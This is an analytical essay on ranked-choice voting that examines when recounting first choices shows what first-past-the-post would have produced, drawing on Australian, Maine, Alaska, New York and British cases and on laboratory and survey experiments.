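On either consistent measure, leaders lose about 1.5 times as often in Australia as in the United States. The American 10.7% and the Australian 10.0% look similar only because they are measured differently. One likely reason for the gap is that Australian voters have to rank every candidate, so their ballots keep transferring to trailing candidates, whereas many American ballots run out of rankings. The party system probably matters too, since Greens voters mostly rank Labor above the Coalition.

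The rate has not always been that high. *Primary Leads Overturned After Preference Distribution* (1998) lists seven of the 148 House seats in that year's election. The best known is Blair, in Queensland, where Pauline Hanson, founder of the right-wing One Nation party, led with 36% of first choices but lost to a Liberal who had 22%.

In Australia, preferences have helped outsiders beat the two big political blocs more often than they have protected the blocs, although Australians who believe the opposite often cite Hanson's defeat. In *Preferences Help Non-Majors Beat Major Parties*, the election analyst Kevin Bonham (2025) listed every case of either kind he could find since 1990 in federal, state and territory elections for single seats. He found 89 in which an independent or smaller-party candidate overtook a major-party candidate who led on first preferences, and ten in which a major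 party overtook an outsider. One Nation, Hanson's party, had gained nine seats this way and lost four.

Bonham warned that he might have missed some seats, and he did miss two federal ones from 2016, one where the Nick Xenophon Team, a small centrist party, overtook a Liberal and one where Labor overtook a Green. The corrected totals of at least 90 and 11 do not change his conclusion. If Australians judged results by first choices, the Coalition would have the most cause for complaint, because it lost 69 of the 89 seats while Labor lost 20.

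His list leaves out contests between the major parties, so it does not give a full national total for any election. For 2022, it includes nine federal seats where candidates from outside the major parties won after trailing on first preferences. In six of those seats, all in cities, independents beat Liberals.

For 2025, the Australian Electoral Commission's *Seats decided on first preferences* (2025) lists the seats where a candidate had an outright majority of first choices, so the leader could not have lost. Every other seat has to be checked individually. In Bradfield, in Sydney, the leader on first choices lost. The Liberal Gisele Kapterian had 38.1% of first choices to 27.0% for the independent Nicolette Boele, but Boele led by 41 votes after preferences, 56,220 to 56,179, in a near-final count reported by The Nightly. Boele won the seat, which was the closest of the 150 according to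 Parliament of Australia's *2025 Australian Federal Election*.

### Other tests on the same ballots

Graham-Squire and McCune used the rankings below first choice to test their 182 American elections from 2004 to 2022 for several other faults. They gathered the ballot records from election offices' websites, from officials who sent them on request and from a public collection that FairVote maintains. About two-thirds of the elections took place in New York, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland, so the results are better evidence about city politics than about partisan contests for statewide office.

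The Condorcet winner lost in two elections, Burlington in 2009 and Alaska's special election in 2022, which are 1.1% of the elections that had a Condorcet winner. Three of the 182 elections (1.6%), including these two, had a spoiler, a losing candidate whose absence from the ballot would have changed the winner. In Alaska, the spoiler was Palin.

The third election with a spoiler was the 2021 Minneapolis city council race in Ward 2. With three candidates left, Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, Robin Wonsley Worlobah 2,879 and Cam Gordon 2,800. After Gordon was eliminated, Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes, 4,056 to 4,037. If Arab had not run, Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635. But Arab would have beaten Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, so the preferences form a cycle and there was no Condorcet winner. Arab, who led the three-way count, could object that the lower rankings kept her from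 winning, but Gordon could object to Arab's presence on the same grounds.

The spoiler figure may be slightly too low because Graham-Squire and McCune could not test every combination of losing candidates in crowded races. They tested the effect of removing each losing candidate individually, but in those races they could test only some of the larger groups. A race with 35 candidates, like the one for mayor of Minneapolis in 2013, has billions of possible combinations.

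Their choice of elections, by contrast, raises the rates. The database leaves out every election in which a candidate had a majority of first choices, and none of these faults can occur in such elections. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 elections were left out for this reason. Including 100 would lower the spoiler rate from 1.6% to about 1.1%.

### Winners without a majority of all ballots

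Exhausted ballots are a much more common problem. They left the winner with less than half of all the votes in 52% of the 182 elections. FairVote puts the share at roughly one-third of American ranked-choice elections. Its figure is lower because the denominator is again different: FairVote includes races that somebody won on first choices. About 60% of its races went to further rounds, and 52% of 60% is 31%.

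Limits on ranking account for some of these shortfalls. Minneapolis lets voters rank three candidates, which is enough to order a field of four, since the unranked candidate is in effect fourth. When five or more are running, a ballot may run out of ranked candidates even though the voter had a preference between the finalists. Winners lacked a majority of all votes in 79% of the races with too few ranks and in 35% of the others.

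Winners who fell short of a majority averaged 43.9% of all votes where there was a limit on how many candidates voters could rank, compared with 47.7% where voters could rank everybody. The five lowest shares in races with a limit were all below 38%, while the lowest without one was 42.2%, in a Republican primary for New York's city council.

The limit on ranks explains only part of the gap between 79% and 35%. Races in which the ballot has too few ranks necessarily have many candidates, and with more candidates, more voters rank neither finalist, however many ranks they are allowed. FairVote's figures suggest that voters' own choices matter more than the limit. In races with several rounds, an average of 7.7% of ballots dropped out because voters had stopped ranking before they had to, 2.1% because of a limit and 0.1% because of an error. Graham-Squire and McCune know of no mathematical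 reason to limit ranks. Abolishing limits would keep some ballots in the count, but many winners would still lack a majority.

Alaska's experience supports this. Its general-election ballot has at most four named candidates, and voters can rank them all. In six of the state's 13 races in the database, the winner still fell short of a majority, though the lowest share was 47.2%.

In 2026 research quoted by FairVote, Sanyukta Deshpande, Nikhil Garg and Sheldon Jacobson used several models of voters' possible preferences to fill in the exhausted ballots from more than 100 recent American elections. They concluded that completing the ballots would be very unlikely to change the outcomes. The result depends on the models, since nobody knows what the voters would have marked, but it suggests that exhaustion more often weakens a winner's claim to a majority than it changes the winner.

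The most extreme case in the database is Malia Cohen's 2010 victory in San Francisco, where she started third and won with 24.3% of all votes. But FairVote's analysis of the ballots found that Cohen would have beaten every other candidate one-on-one. First-past-the-post would not have produced a stronger mandate. A candidate's total never falls during a ranked count, and the winner ends with more votes than anyone else reached, so whoever led on first choices must have had less than 24.3%.

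### Elections in 2026

Maine officials ran ranked counts in five of the June primaries (Maine Department of the Secretary of State, 2026). The table below shows the results of the three primaries for governor and Congress. The last column multiplies the winner's share of the final round by the share of ballots that reached it.

| Primary | First-choice leader | Winner | Winner's share of final round | Ballots reaching final round | Winner's share of all ballots |
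|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor, Democratic | Shah, 27% | Pingree | 56% | 91% | about 51% |
| Governor, Republican | Charles, 38% | Charles | 60% | 77% | about 46% |
| 2nd District, Democratic | Baldacci, 32% | Dunlap | 52% | 87% | about 45% |

Two of the three candidates who led in first choices lost. Joe Baldacci led Matthew Dunlap 32% to 29% in first choices, but Dunlap overtook him by winning 63% of the votes transferred to either of them.

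The Press Herald (2026) reported that on the Republican side, Bobby Charles kept his lead even though several rivals had formed alliances that excluded him. Among the 24,363 voters who ranked an eliminated candidate first and also ranked a finalist, Ben Midgley beat Charles by 56% to 44%. Charles started so far ahead that he needed only a minority of these voters to win.

Someone who counts only first choices would most readily dispute Pingree's win, since she trailed by almost four points. She is also the only one of the three winners with a majority of all the ballots. Charles led on first choices but lacked a majority of all the ballots, because more than a fifth of Republican ballots named neither him nor Midgley. Dunlap had neither a first-choice lead nor a majority of all the ballots. FairVote found from the cast vote record that all three would have beaten each of their rivals one-on-one.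 Pingree's closest one-on-one contest would have been against Bellows, who was fourth on first choices but whom 48% would have preferred to Pingree.

Two of the three first-round leaders lost, which is far above the national rate, but three elections are too few to show a trend. These elections are also a selected group, because a primary goes to a ranked count only if nobody wins outright. For example, Graham Platner won the Democratic nomination for the US Senate on the same day by a wide margin and without transfers, according to ABC News' *Pingree and Charles will compete for Maine governor* (2026).

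Alaska had three statewide contests in November, and the first-choice leader won each one. In the US House race, Begich, now the Republican incumbent, had 47.5% of first choices to 41.7% for the independent Bill Hill. Begich won the final round by 51.35% to 48.65%, according to *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026). Transfers cut his lead from 5.8 percentage points to 2.7. Of the voters who had put the Democrat Eric Hafner first, 45% went to Hill and 6% to Begich, and the Libertarian Jim McDermott's voters leaned slightly to Hill.

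In the other two races, the Democrats Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, running for governor, and Mary Peltola, running for the Senate, each won a narrow majority of first choices, so no transfers were needed. FairVote used the cast vote record to continue both counts down to two candidates, and Kreiss-Tomkins finished with 57.4% and Peltola with 52.1%. The ranked-choice and first-past-the-post winners therefore match in three Alaska races if we count all races with three or more candidates, but in only one if we count just the races that needed transfers. Alaskans also voted that day to keep their voting system.

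Voters in Washington, DC, first ranked candidates in the June primary and did so again in the November general election. The winners of the mayoral and congressional delegate races had majorities of first choices, so first-past-the-post would have elected the same people from those ballots. Six other races went to a ranked count. One filled two at-large council seats, so it falls outside a comparison of single-winner rules. The other five were for neighbourhood commissions, advisory bodies whose members each represent about 2,000 residents.

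*Results from Washington, DC's ranked choice voting general election* (Reisman, 2026) gives the winners' preliminary shares of first choices in those five races as 30%, 39%, 43%, 44% and 46%. These shares alone do not show who would have won under first-past-the-post, because a candidate with 46% could have been in first place or behind someone with 48%. The comparison needs the first-choice totals for every candidate.

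### What a recount establishes

A recount comparison settles who led in first choices, which is useful because disputes often start with that question. But it sorts elections into two groups, agreement and disagreement, and a trivial difference can move an election from one group to the other.

In a February 2025 by-election for Prahran, a state seat in Melbourne, the Liberals finished the first-choice count one vote ahead of the Greens and won after preferences by a margin that Bonham put at about 1,000. If one Liberal voter had put the Greens first instead, the Liberals would still have won, but the result would have counted as a come-from-behind win. A list of first-count leaders who lost is therefore more informative if it includes how far ahead they were and how heavily they lost.

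The lower rankings also show whether each rule elects the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat every other candidate one-on-one. A first-choice leader who loses in the final round, as Shah did by 24,800 ballots, has lost a one-on-one contest and so cannot be the Condorcet winner. FairVote has enough data to check more than 400 American elections, and ranked-choice voting failed to elect the Condorcet winner in only two, Burlington and Alaska. Counting first choices alone would have failed to do so about 30 times, because nearly all of the come-from-behind winners were Condorcet winners.

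A difference of about 30 to 2 is strong evidence for anyone who judges results by one-on-one majorities, though not for someone who gives a first choice more weight than a second. The figure of 30 also assumes that voters would have made the same first choices under first-past-the-post. Shah's 27% came from voters who knew they could rank other candidates below their favourite, in a primary where Pingree, Jackson and Bellows had asked their supporters to rank one another.

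## Why a recount does not show what first-past-the-post would have produced

A recount by first choices applies the first-past-the-post rule to ballots cast under ranked choice. If the election had been held under first-past-the-post, some voters would have marked a different name, and some candidates would have campaigned differently or stayed out. Jared Golden won Maine's 2018 congressional race under ranked choice, and quite small changes of this kind would have given him the seat under first-past-the-post too.

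### Three versions of the question

"Who would have won under first-past-the-post?" can mean three things. A recount comparison recounts the same ballots. A same-preferences comparison keeps the candidates and voters' opinions of them fixed, but lets people vote as they would if they had only one choice. A full counterfactual also lets the candidates, campaigns, primaries and turnout change.

If only the first choices on the Maine ballots are counted, Bruce Poliquin beats Golden by 2,171 votes. Whether he would have won under first-past-the-post, with voters' preferences unchanged, depends on the 23,427 people who ranked one of the two independents, Tiffany Bond and William Hoar, first. Of these, 10,427 preferred Golden to Poliquin and 4,747 preferred Poliquin to Golden. Under first-past-the-post, some of them would have voted for Golden or Poliquin instead, since neither independent was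 likely to win. Golden would have won if just over 38% of each group had voted for the one they preferred, which is about 5,800 people, or 2% of those who voted.

The full counterfactual depends on whether the independents would have run at all. If both had stayed out and their supporters had followed their rankings, Golden would have won by 3,509 votes, as he did in the final round. Bond could plausibly have stayed out, because she told the court she had counted on ranked-choice voting to keep her from being a spoiler. But independents do run in Maine under plurality rules. Eliot Cutler, an independent, won about 36% of the vote for governor in 2010, when Paul LePage won with less than 38%.

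In 1951, the French political scientist Maurice Duverger distinguished between the mechanical and psychological effects of a voting rule. The mechanical effect is how the rule turns a given set of votes into winners. The psychological effect is how voters and politicians change their behaviour because they anticipate the mechanical effect. A recount measures only the mechanical effect.

### Alaska in August 2022

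Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House is a harder case because a recount of first choices gives the same winner as the ranked count. The Democrat Mary Peltola beat the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich in both. In *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, Clelland (2023) sorted the ballots in the cast vote record as follows, and her totals match the official results.

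| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

Peltola led Palin by 16,826 votes, but the two Republicans together had 60% of first choices. Under first-past-the-post, many Republican voters would have had a reason to abandon one of their candidates to keep Peltola out. The result would have depended on which candidate they abandoned and which voters switched.

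| Who votes for their second choice | Peltola | Palin | Begich | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the recount) | 75,799 | 58,973 | 53,810 | Peltola |
| All Begich voters who had one | 91,266 | 86,026 | 11,290 | Peltola |
| Only the Begich voters who preferred Palin to Peltola | 75,799 | 86,026 | 26,757 | Palin |
| All Palin voters who had one | 79,451 | 21,272 | 87,859 | Begich |

If Begich's voters had moved to their second choices in equal proportions, Peltola would have won no matter how many moved. But equal proportions are not very likely. Begich voters who preferred Palin to Peltola could see that Peltola was the threat, while those who preferred Peltola had less reason to leave Begich, because she was already ahead. If 63% of the Begich voters who preferred Palin had moved to her and the rest of his voters had stayed with him, Palin would have won.

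For Begich to win, about 72% of the Palin voters with a second choice, or some 27,300 people, would have had to vote for that second choice instead. This would have required a great deal of coordination behind a candidate who was running third. Palin's voters would have needed to believe that Begich was the stronger Republican, and polls of first choices alone would have suggested the opposite. A Begich victory therefore looks like the least likely outcome in the table, although he was the Condorcet winner.

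The first choices on the ranked ballots are also an imperfect record of sincere opinion. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that 5,400 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last would have done better to rank Begich first, since Palin would then have been eliminated before him and he would have beaten Peltola. Switches by 2,582 of them would have been enough, because each one takes a vote from Palin and adds one to Begich. The text of Graham-Squire and McCune's paper gives the number who preferred Begich to Peltola as 93,052, but its table of ballots adds up to 87,888, close to Clelland's 87,859.

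A party primary could have left only one Republican on the August ballot. Palin would have lost to Peltola by 86,026 to 91,266, while Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451. Palin led Begich by 5,163 among voters who ranked a Republican first, so a primary limited to those voters would have nominated her. A more open primary might have nominated Begich, because Peltola's supporters preferred him to Palin by about ten to one. If roughly 6,300 of them had voted in the primary at that ratio, they would have overturned Palin's lead.

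Under a traditional system of party nominations, Peltola might not have been the Democratic candidate. She reached the August ballot by finishing fourth, with about 10% of the vote, in a 48-candidate primary from which four advanced. The independent Al Gross, who finished third, then withdrew. In party nominations, each party would have chosen its candidate from a different field and with different voters. The August ballots contain no information about those contests, so they cannot show which of the one-on-one races Alaskans would have faced.

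### How many people would vote differently

Recounting only the first choices on ranked ballots may not show who would have won under first-past-the-post, because some voters might have voted differently under that rule. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) gives an example in which 49% of voters prefer George W. Bush, 48% prefer Al Gore, and 3% prefer Ralph Nader and rank Gore second. A ranked count elects Gore with 51%, while a recount of first choices elects Bush. But if Nader's supporters had only one vote and gave it to Gore, Gore would win under both rules.

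Green-Armytage calls this strategy compromising. He measured how often it could succeed in simulated elections, using two mathematical models of voters' preferences and the ratings Americans gave real politicians in surveys since 1968. Of the eight voting rules he compared, plurality was the most vulnerable to compromising, and ranked-choice voting was the least vulnerable to strategic voting of all kinds. He counted an election as vulnerable if some group of voters could have changed the result in their favor. This is a weak test, because real voters seldom know enough to try.

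Eggers and Nowacki address that weakness in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, using a method that allows for uncertainty about the result and does not assume that everybody else votes sincerely. They find that voters have less to gain from strategy under ranked-choice voting than under first-past-the-post. This suggests that a recount will usually give minor candidates more votes than they would get in a real first-past-the-post election. Researchers have to observe the same people, or people with the same preferences, voting under both rules to find out how many more.

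Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues (2012), in *Sorting Out Mechanical and Psychological Effects in Candidate Elections*, had the same groups vote under plurality and a two-round runoff in 23 laboratory sessions in Paris, Lille and Montreal. Most sessions had 21 participants and six had 63, for a total of about 735 people. Participants drew positions on a line from 0 to 20, and five candidates stood at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19. Participants were paid for one election, picked at random. They received 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between their position and the winner's, so everyone preferred the nearest candidate. Each group voted four times under each rule and learned the results after every election.

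The central candidate, at 10, was always the Condorcet winner. He won 49% of the 92 plurality elections and 58% of the 92 runoff elections, a nine-point difference that was not statistically significant. Applying the runoff rule to the votes cast under plurality would have produced a much bigger difference. He finished first or second in 71% of the plurality elections and would have won any runoff he reached, so the mechanical effect of the runoff rule was 22 points in his favour. His actual gain was 13 points smaller because people voted differently under the runoff rule.

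Recounting ranked ballots means inferring in the opposite direction, from votes cast under another rule to a plurality result. The same data can test this inference too. The central candidate led the first round in 37% of the runoff elections, so recounting those rounds as plurality contests would make him the winner 37% of the time. He won 49% of the actual plurality elections.

Van der Straeten and colleagues attribute the gap to how participants adapted. Under plurality, the early results showed which two candidates were in contention, and participants switched to the one nearer to them, often the central candidate. Under the runoff rule, three candidates stayed in contention. Supporters of the candidates at 1 and 19 switched to those at 6 and 14, and the central candidate came third more often as the series went on.

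Ranked ballots could produce a larger error than this. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten et al., 2010), which analysed the same series of experiments, reported that participants voted strategically in one-round elections but sincerely under the single transferable vote, which is equivalent to ranked-choice voting when there is one office to fill. In a group of 21, sincere first choices would split almost evenly among the five candidates. Two voters were exactly halfway between the central candidate and a neighbour, and the central candidate would lead outright only if both put him first. A recount would therefore usually give the win to someone else, even though the central candidate won about half of the actual plurality elections.

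These were artificial elections in which everyone knew how opinion was distributed. Three Ontario Votes, a project run by political scientists at four Canadian universities, used the real provincial election of October 2011. Visitors to its website read about three voting systems and filled in a ballot for each, and 4,178 eligible voters completed all three. About 500 of them, or 12%, ranked one party first on the ranked ballot but voted for another under first-past-the-post.

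The sample was far from representative, as only 10.5% voted Progressive Conservative, compared with 35% in the election. After the researchers weighted the responses to match the actual result, the Greens had 6.5% of first choices on the ranked ballot, compared with 2.9% in the election. The Liberals fell from 37.6% to 33.6% and the Progressive Conservatives from 35.4% to 32.7%. If Ontario had used ranked ballots, a recount by first choices would have given the Greens more than twice the share they received under first-past-the-post.

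On those figures, more than half of the people who would put the Greens first on a ranked ballot vote for another party when they have only one choice. In Maine, the recount's result would have changed if 38% of the independents' supporters who preferred one of the major candidates had voted for that candidate instead. The comparison is rough, because people who volunteer to try three kinds of ballot probably think more about strategy than most, and Bond's voters may have been less willing to switch than Ontario's Greens. Even so, it is hard to treat Poliquin as the clear first-past-the-post winner.

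In a similar American study, the Electoral Reform Research Group's *Choosing to Vote As Usual*, André Blais, Carolina Plescia and Semra Sevi asked people to vote on the same candidates four times, using a single vote, approval voting, a ranking and a score. One survey covered states voting in the 2020 Super Tuesday Democratic primaries and used six real candidates. The other was national and used fictional candidates. The brief reports that more than 60% of respondents chose the single vote as their favourite method. It does not report how many changed their first choice between ballots, so it gives no estimate of the error in a recount.

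### The same assumption in reverse

British researchers made the recount's assumption in the opposite direction before the May 2011 referendum on adopting ranked-choice voting, which Britons call the Alternative Vote. They had first-past-the-post votes from the 2010 general election and wanted to estimate the result of a ranked count. Sanders, Clarke and colleagues (2011), in *Simulating the Effects of the Alternative Vote in the 2010 UK General Election*, estimated that the Liberal Democrats, the third-largest party, would have won 89 seats instead of 57, enough to form a majority government with either Labour or the Conservatives.

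The estimate drew on about 14,000 survey respondents in England, Scotland and Wales, who reported how they had voted and filled in a mock ranked ballot. The researchers calculated how each party's supporters split their second preferences. Among Labour voters in England, for example, 66% chose the Liberal Democrats. They then applied these proportions to the real vote totals in each constituency, which changed the winner in 43 seats. Sanders and Whiteley cautioned that respondents had not experienced a campaign in which parties advised them how to rank.

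The simulation also treated people's first-past-the-post votes as their first preferences, although the mock ballots contained information about whom they would rank first. The economist David Hugh-Jones used that information to estimate first preferences as well. In his 2011 blog post, which gives the seat totals, the Liberal Democrats' gain fell to about ten seats. The published version, *Comment on David Sanders et al.* (2011), put the gain at ten or fewer and concluded that a majority coalition with Labour would probably not have been feasible.

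Rallings and Thrasher (2010), in *Suppose UK voters accept the Alternative Vote in the May referendum*, changed a different assumption. They kept the survey's second preferences but assumed that some voters would not express any. Survey respondents usually complete a mock ballot when a pollster asks them to, but real voters often stop after one name. In Queensland, where ranking more than one candidate was optional, 63% of voters ranked only one in 2009.

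| Assumption about voters in 2010 | Liberal Democrat gain in seats |
|---|---|
| First choices as in the real election, with second preferences from the survey (Sanders and colleagues) | 32 |
| First choices also estimated from the survey (Hugh-Jones) | about 10 |
| 35% of Conservative and Labour voters and 25% of others rank one party (Rallings and Thrasher) | 19 |
| 50% of Conservative and Labour voters and 35% of others rank one party (Rallings and Thrasher) | 15 |

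All these estimates concern the same election, and none allows for different candidates or campaigns. Even with the parties and their popularity held constant, letting first choices change removed about two-thirds of the original gain, so the original estimate depended heavily on the assumption that first choices stay the same. The gain probably shrank because some people who voted Liberal Democrat did so tactically and would have put the party they preferred first on a ranked ballot.

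### Candidates and turnout

The choice of voting rule affects candidates before anyone votes. Green-Armytage also used his simulations to test how often a losing candidate could get a result they preferred by dropping out. This incentive, which he calls strategic exit, was more common under plurality than under any other rule he tested. Strategic exit gives minor candidates a reason not to run, and compromising gives their supporters a reason not to vote for them. Together, these incentives could help explain why countries that use plurality tend to have two main parties.

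Simulations show that candidates have an incentive to withdraw, but not how many would do so. People also enter races they expect to lose because of ambition, money or a wish to publicise a cause, as Maine's independents illustrate. A recount keeps every candidate in the race, but an estimate based on incentives alone would therefore remove too many.

The effects of a voting rule can also build up over years, and a recount of one election's ballots cannot correct for them. When the political scientist Chris Hanretty (2015) simulated the 2015 British election under the Alternative Vote, he warned that the party system itself might have been different. He suggested that the threat from the UK Independence Party might never have developed in the same way, and that the Liberal Democrats would have been much more successful in government if Britain had adopted the new system in 2011.

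The effect of ranked-choice voting on turnout is hard to study because places are not assigned voting rules at random. American cities and states have generally adopted ranked-choice voting by referendum, often alongside other changes or campaigns meant to raise turnout. *Vote to Give* (Liu 2024) reviews the research and describes the observational findings as mixed and only correlational.

Liu's own experiment did use random assignment. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University could vote in five weekly contests in September and October 2024, each giving $500 to one of three charities. Some voted by plurality and some by ranked-choice voting. Others filled in a ranked ballot on which only the first choice counted, so the method used in a recount was the actual voting rule. Liu had first surveyed other students to find charities that appealed mainly to liberals, such as Planned Parenthood, mainly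 to conservatives, such as Samaritan's Purse, or to both.

In contests that divided liberals from conservatives, students who voted by ranked choice were 11 percentage points more likely to take part in a later contest than those who voted by plurality. This effect is large relative to the average return rate of about 18%. Students who ranked the options but had only their first choices counted returned at about the same rate as plurality voters, so ranking alone did not bring people back. Those who returned more often were students whose second choice had won a ranked count. In contests between charities with broad appeal, the voting rule made no difference to how many students returned.

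Liu treats these results as an upper limit because the students were more educated than most voters and the contests were chosen to make an effect easy to detect. Charity votes on one campus cannot establish how much turnout would change in an election for Congress. But they do suggest that who votes may depend on the voting rule, particularly after several elections. A recount cannot capture any such difference because it includes only people who voted under ranked-choice voting.

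### Campaigns and New York's 2025 mayoral primary

Ranked-choice voting gives candidates a reason to seek second choices from their rivals' supporters. Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, used simulations to calculate which voters a candidate gains most by winning over. Candidates benefited from appealing to a wider range of voters under ranked-choice voting than under first-past-the-post, but they still gained far more from their own base than from opposing groups. The differences between voting rules grew with the number of candidates and shrank when voters behaved strategically.

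The 2020 race for San Francisco's 7th District shows that under ranked choice, a candidate can benefit from helping a rival. Joel Engardio led when three candidates remained but lost to Myrna Melgar after Vilaska Nguyen was eliminated. Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024), in *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*, calculate that Engardio could have won with 2,192 more first-choice votes, or with 798 more for Nguyen, which would have eliminated Melgar. He could hardly have planned to help Nguyen, since too much help would have risked electing Nguyen. Under first-past-the-post, Engardio, as the first-choice leader, would have had no reason to help anyone else.

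Deshpande and colleagues find that this kind of uncertainty also explains alliances. If candidates knew exactly how people would vote, an alliance generally could not benefit all its partners, because only one can win. But when nobody knows which partner will last longest, each can expect to benefit from asking their supporters to rank the others.

New York City's Democratic primary for mayor on 24 June 2025 became the best-known American example. Voters could rank up to five of the eleven candidates on the ballot. Andrew Cuomo, the former governor, had led the polls for most of the campaign. On 13 June, the day before early voting began, Zohran Mamdani, a state assembly member, and Brad Lander, the city comptroller, each asked their supporters to rank the other second. Mamdani made a similar agreement with Michael Blake, a former assembly member, three days later.

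Mamdani finished with about 44% of first choices to Cuomo's 36% and Lander's 11%, and beat Cuomo in the final round by 56% to 44%. A recount using only first choices therefore gives the same winner. But Mamdani and Lander had campaigned together in the closing days because each could gain from being ranked by the other's voters. If voters could have chosen only one candidate, Lander would have been under pressure to withdraw, and his supporters would have been under pressure to vote for someone else.

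Pressure to unite behind one candidate against Cuomo could have helped Mamdani. If Lander's supporters had moved to him in June, his lead over Cuomo would have grown. Earlier pressure could have hurt him. Mamdani began the year with very little support in the polls, while Lander already held citywide office, so voters who wanted to stop Cuomo might have settled on Lander before Mamdani became well known. Although the final rankings are good evidence about a contest between Mamdani and Cuomo in June, they are poor evidence about who would have emerged as Cuomo's main opponent in March.

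The general election in November used first-past-the-post, and the candidates behaved differently than in the primary. Cuomo ran again, this time as an independent. The incumbent mayor, Eric Adams, dropped out in September and later endorsed him. Cuomo's allies pressed the Republican, Curtis Sliwa, to drop out too, and Cuomo argued that a vote for Sliwa would help Mamdani. Sliwa stayed in but won only about 7%, down from 28% as the Republican candidate four years earlier. Mamdani won with just over half of the vote. The November electorate was larger and included Republicans and independents, so the two elections differed in more than the voting rule. Still, one would expect efforts to remove a third candidate and win over his supporters when voters cannot name a second choice.

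For decades before New York adopted ranked-choice voting, its citywide primaries went to a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody reached 40%, so first-past-the-post was not the obvious alternative in the primary. Mamdani had enough first choices to avoid a runoff. But if the leader had only 35%, the old rule would have required one, and a recount by first choices could not show who would have won it.

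### When a recount is a good estimate

A recount assumes that nobody would have voted differently under first-past-the-post, but in Ontario 12% of participants did. Recounts still have advantages, because they use votes cast in a real election and anyone can check them. Every alternative involves guesswork, and people who run simulations can choose assumptions that give the answer they prefer, as the range of British estimates shows.

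That assumption matters little when one candidate has a majority of first choices. Those voters have no reason to abandon a favourite who is already winning, and the other voters are too few to change the result. One candidate had such a majority in about 40% of the American races that FairVote counted.

A recount is also fairly reliable when the first-choice leader would beat every rival one-on-one. Strategic voters under first-past-the-post tend to gather around two candidates, and if the leader is one of them, the leader wins regardless of who the other is. Mamdani met this condition against Cuomo, whom he beat one-on-one. Peltola's first-choice lead in Alaska might not have held, because more voters preferred Begich to her. Cases like Alaska's are rare, so when the recount and the ranked-choice count produce the same winner, the recount is usually a reasonable guide to what the same voters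 would have done with the same candidates.

A recount is much less reliable after a come-from-behind win. If voters under first-past-the-post had concentrated on the two finalists, the ranked-choice winner could easily have won under that rule too. People cite recounts mostly in disputes over these wins, where the apparent first-past-the-post winner can change if a modest number of voters back a finalist instead of their favorite. FairVote's figure of 31 changed winners in 487 races probably overstates how often the same voters, choosing among the same candidates, would have elected someone else under first-past-the-post.

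Voters do not always narrow the field successfully, though. Cutler and the Democrat divided most of the vote against LePage in 2010, and in the laboratory plurality elections, where participants had money at stake and saw repeated results, the Condorcet winner lost about half the time. Some of the 31 first-choice leaders would surely have won under first-past-the-post, but the ballots alone are not enough to tell which ones.

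To estimate the full effect of changing the voting rule, researchers have to compare places that changed it with similar places that did not, before and after the change. If they can separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of whatever led people to adopt it, they can estimate its average effect on turnout or the number of candidates, but they cannot determine who would have won a particular race.

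For a particular race, a range of possible results is more informative than a single winner. Clelland gives such a range for approval voting, under which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. She calculates that Begich could have received between 53,810 and 135,266 votes in Alaska, depending on how many people also voted for their second choice, and she uses results from cities with approval voting to judge which part of the range is realistic. The same approach gives a very wide range for Maine's Democratic primary for governor in June 2026. Nirav Shah wins a recount with 27%, but any one of Hannah Pingree, Troy Jackson and Shenna Bellows could have beaten him with votes from the 17,860 people who put the last-placed candidate, Angus King III, first.

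## Experiments on voters' satisfaction with results under different rules

A Maine Republican who was dissatisfied with Jared Golden's election in 2018 could have been objecting to a Democrat winning, to the vote transfers that elected him, or to a voting rule that the state's Republicans already opposed. An experiment can separate these reasons by randomly assigning people to different voting rules, which makes the groups alike on average in party, age and everything else. If the groups then differ in satisfaction by more than chance would explain, the rule caused the difference.

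Researchers can also keep the voting rule the same and vary how the candidate won, so that some participants judge a winner who led throughout and others judge one who overtook the leader. This difference is close to what people argue about after a disputed count. The drawback is that the elections are usually invented and most participants have never used ranked-choice voting.

### Coming from behind in one count or two

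Joseph Cerrone and Cynthia McClintock ran the experiment most relevant to Maine. Between 19 October and 8 November 2020, they surveyed 3,471 registered voters from across the country, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They avoided a Maine-only sample because it would mostly have reflected the state's partisan dispute over the voting rule.

Participants judged the results of elections modelled on the 2018 race and held under plurality, ranked-choice voting or a two-round runoff. Under ranked-choice voting and the runoff, the winner had either led the first round or come from behind. Plurality has only one round, so the nearest equivalent to a come-from-behind winner was a winner without a majority, who might well have lost if there had been another round.

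Cerrone and McClintock (2023), in *Come‐from‐behind victories under ranked‐choice voting and runoff*, report that participants were fairly satisfied with plurality and runoff results and significantly less satisfied with ranked-choice results. A come-from-behind win significantly reduced satisfaction under ranked-choice voting and had a weaker negative effect under a runoff. The researchers were surprised that participants did not mind a plurality winner who lacked a majority.

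The comparison with runoffs is the most informative part because both rules overturn a first-round lead when the leader falls short of a majority and then loses to one opponent. If people objected to that in itself, they should have objected equally to both rules. They may have objected less to runoffs because everyone can vote again and the leader visibly loses a second contest, whereas a ranked count removes the lead during a tabulation that few people watch. Or Americans may simply be more familiar with runoffs. The experiment's results are consistent with both explanations.

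Many participants seem to have applied something like the first-past-the-post standard. They treated a lead in first choices as a claim to the office, and they did not treat the lack of a majority as a serious defect. This is evidence only about whether people see a result as legitimate, but it gives election officials a reason to expect complaints when the first-choice leader loses.

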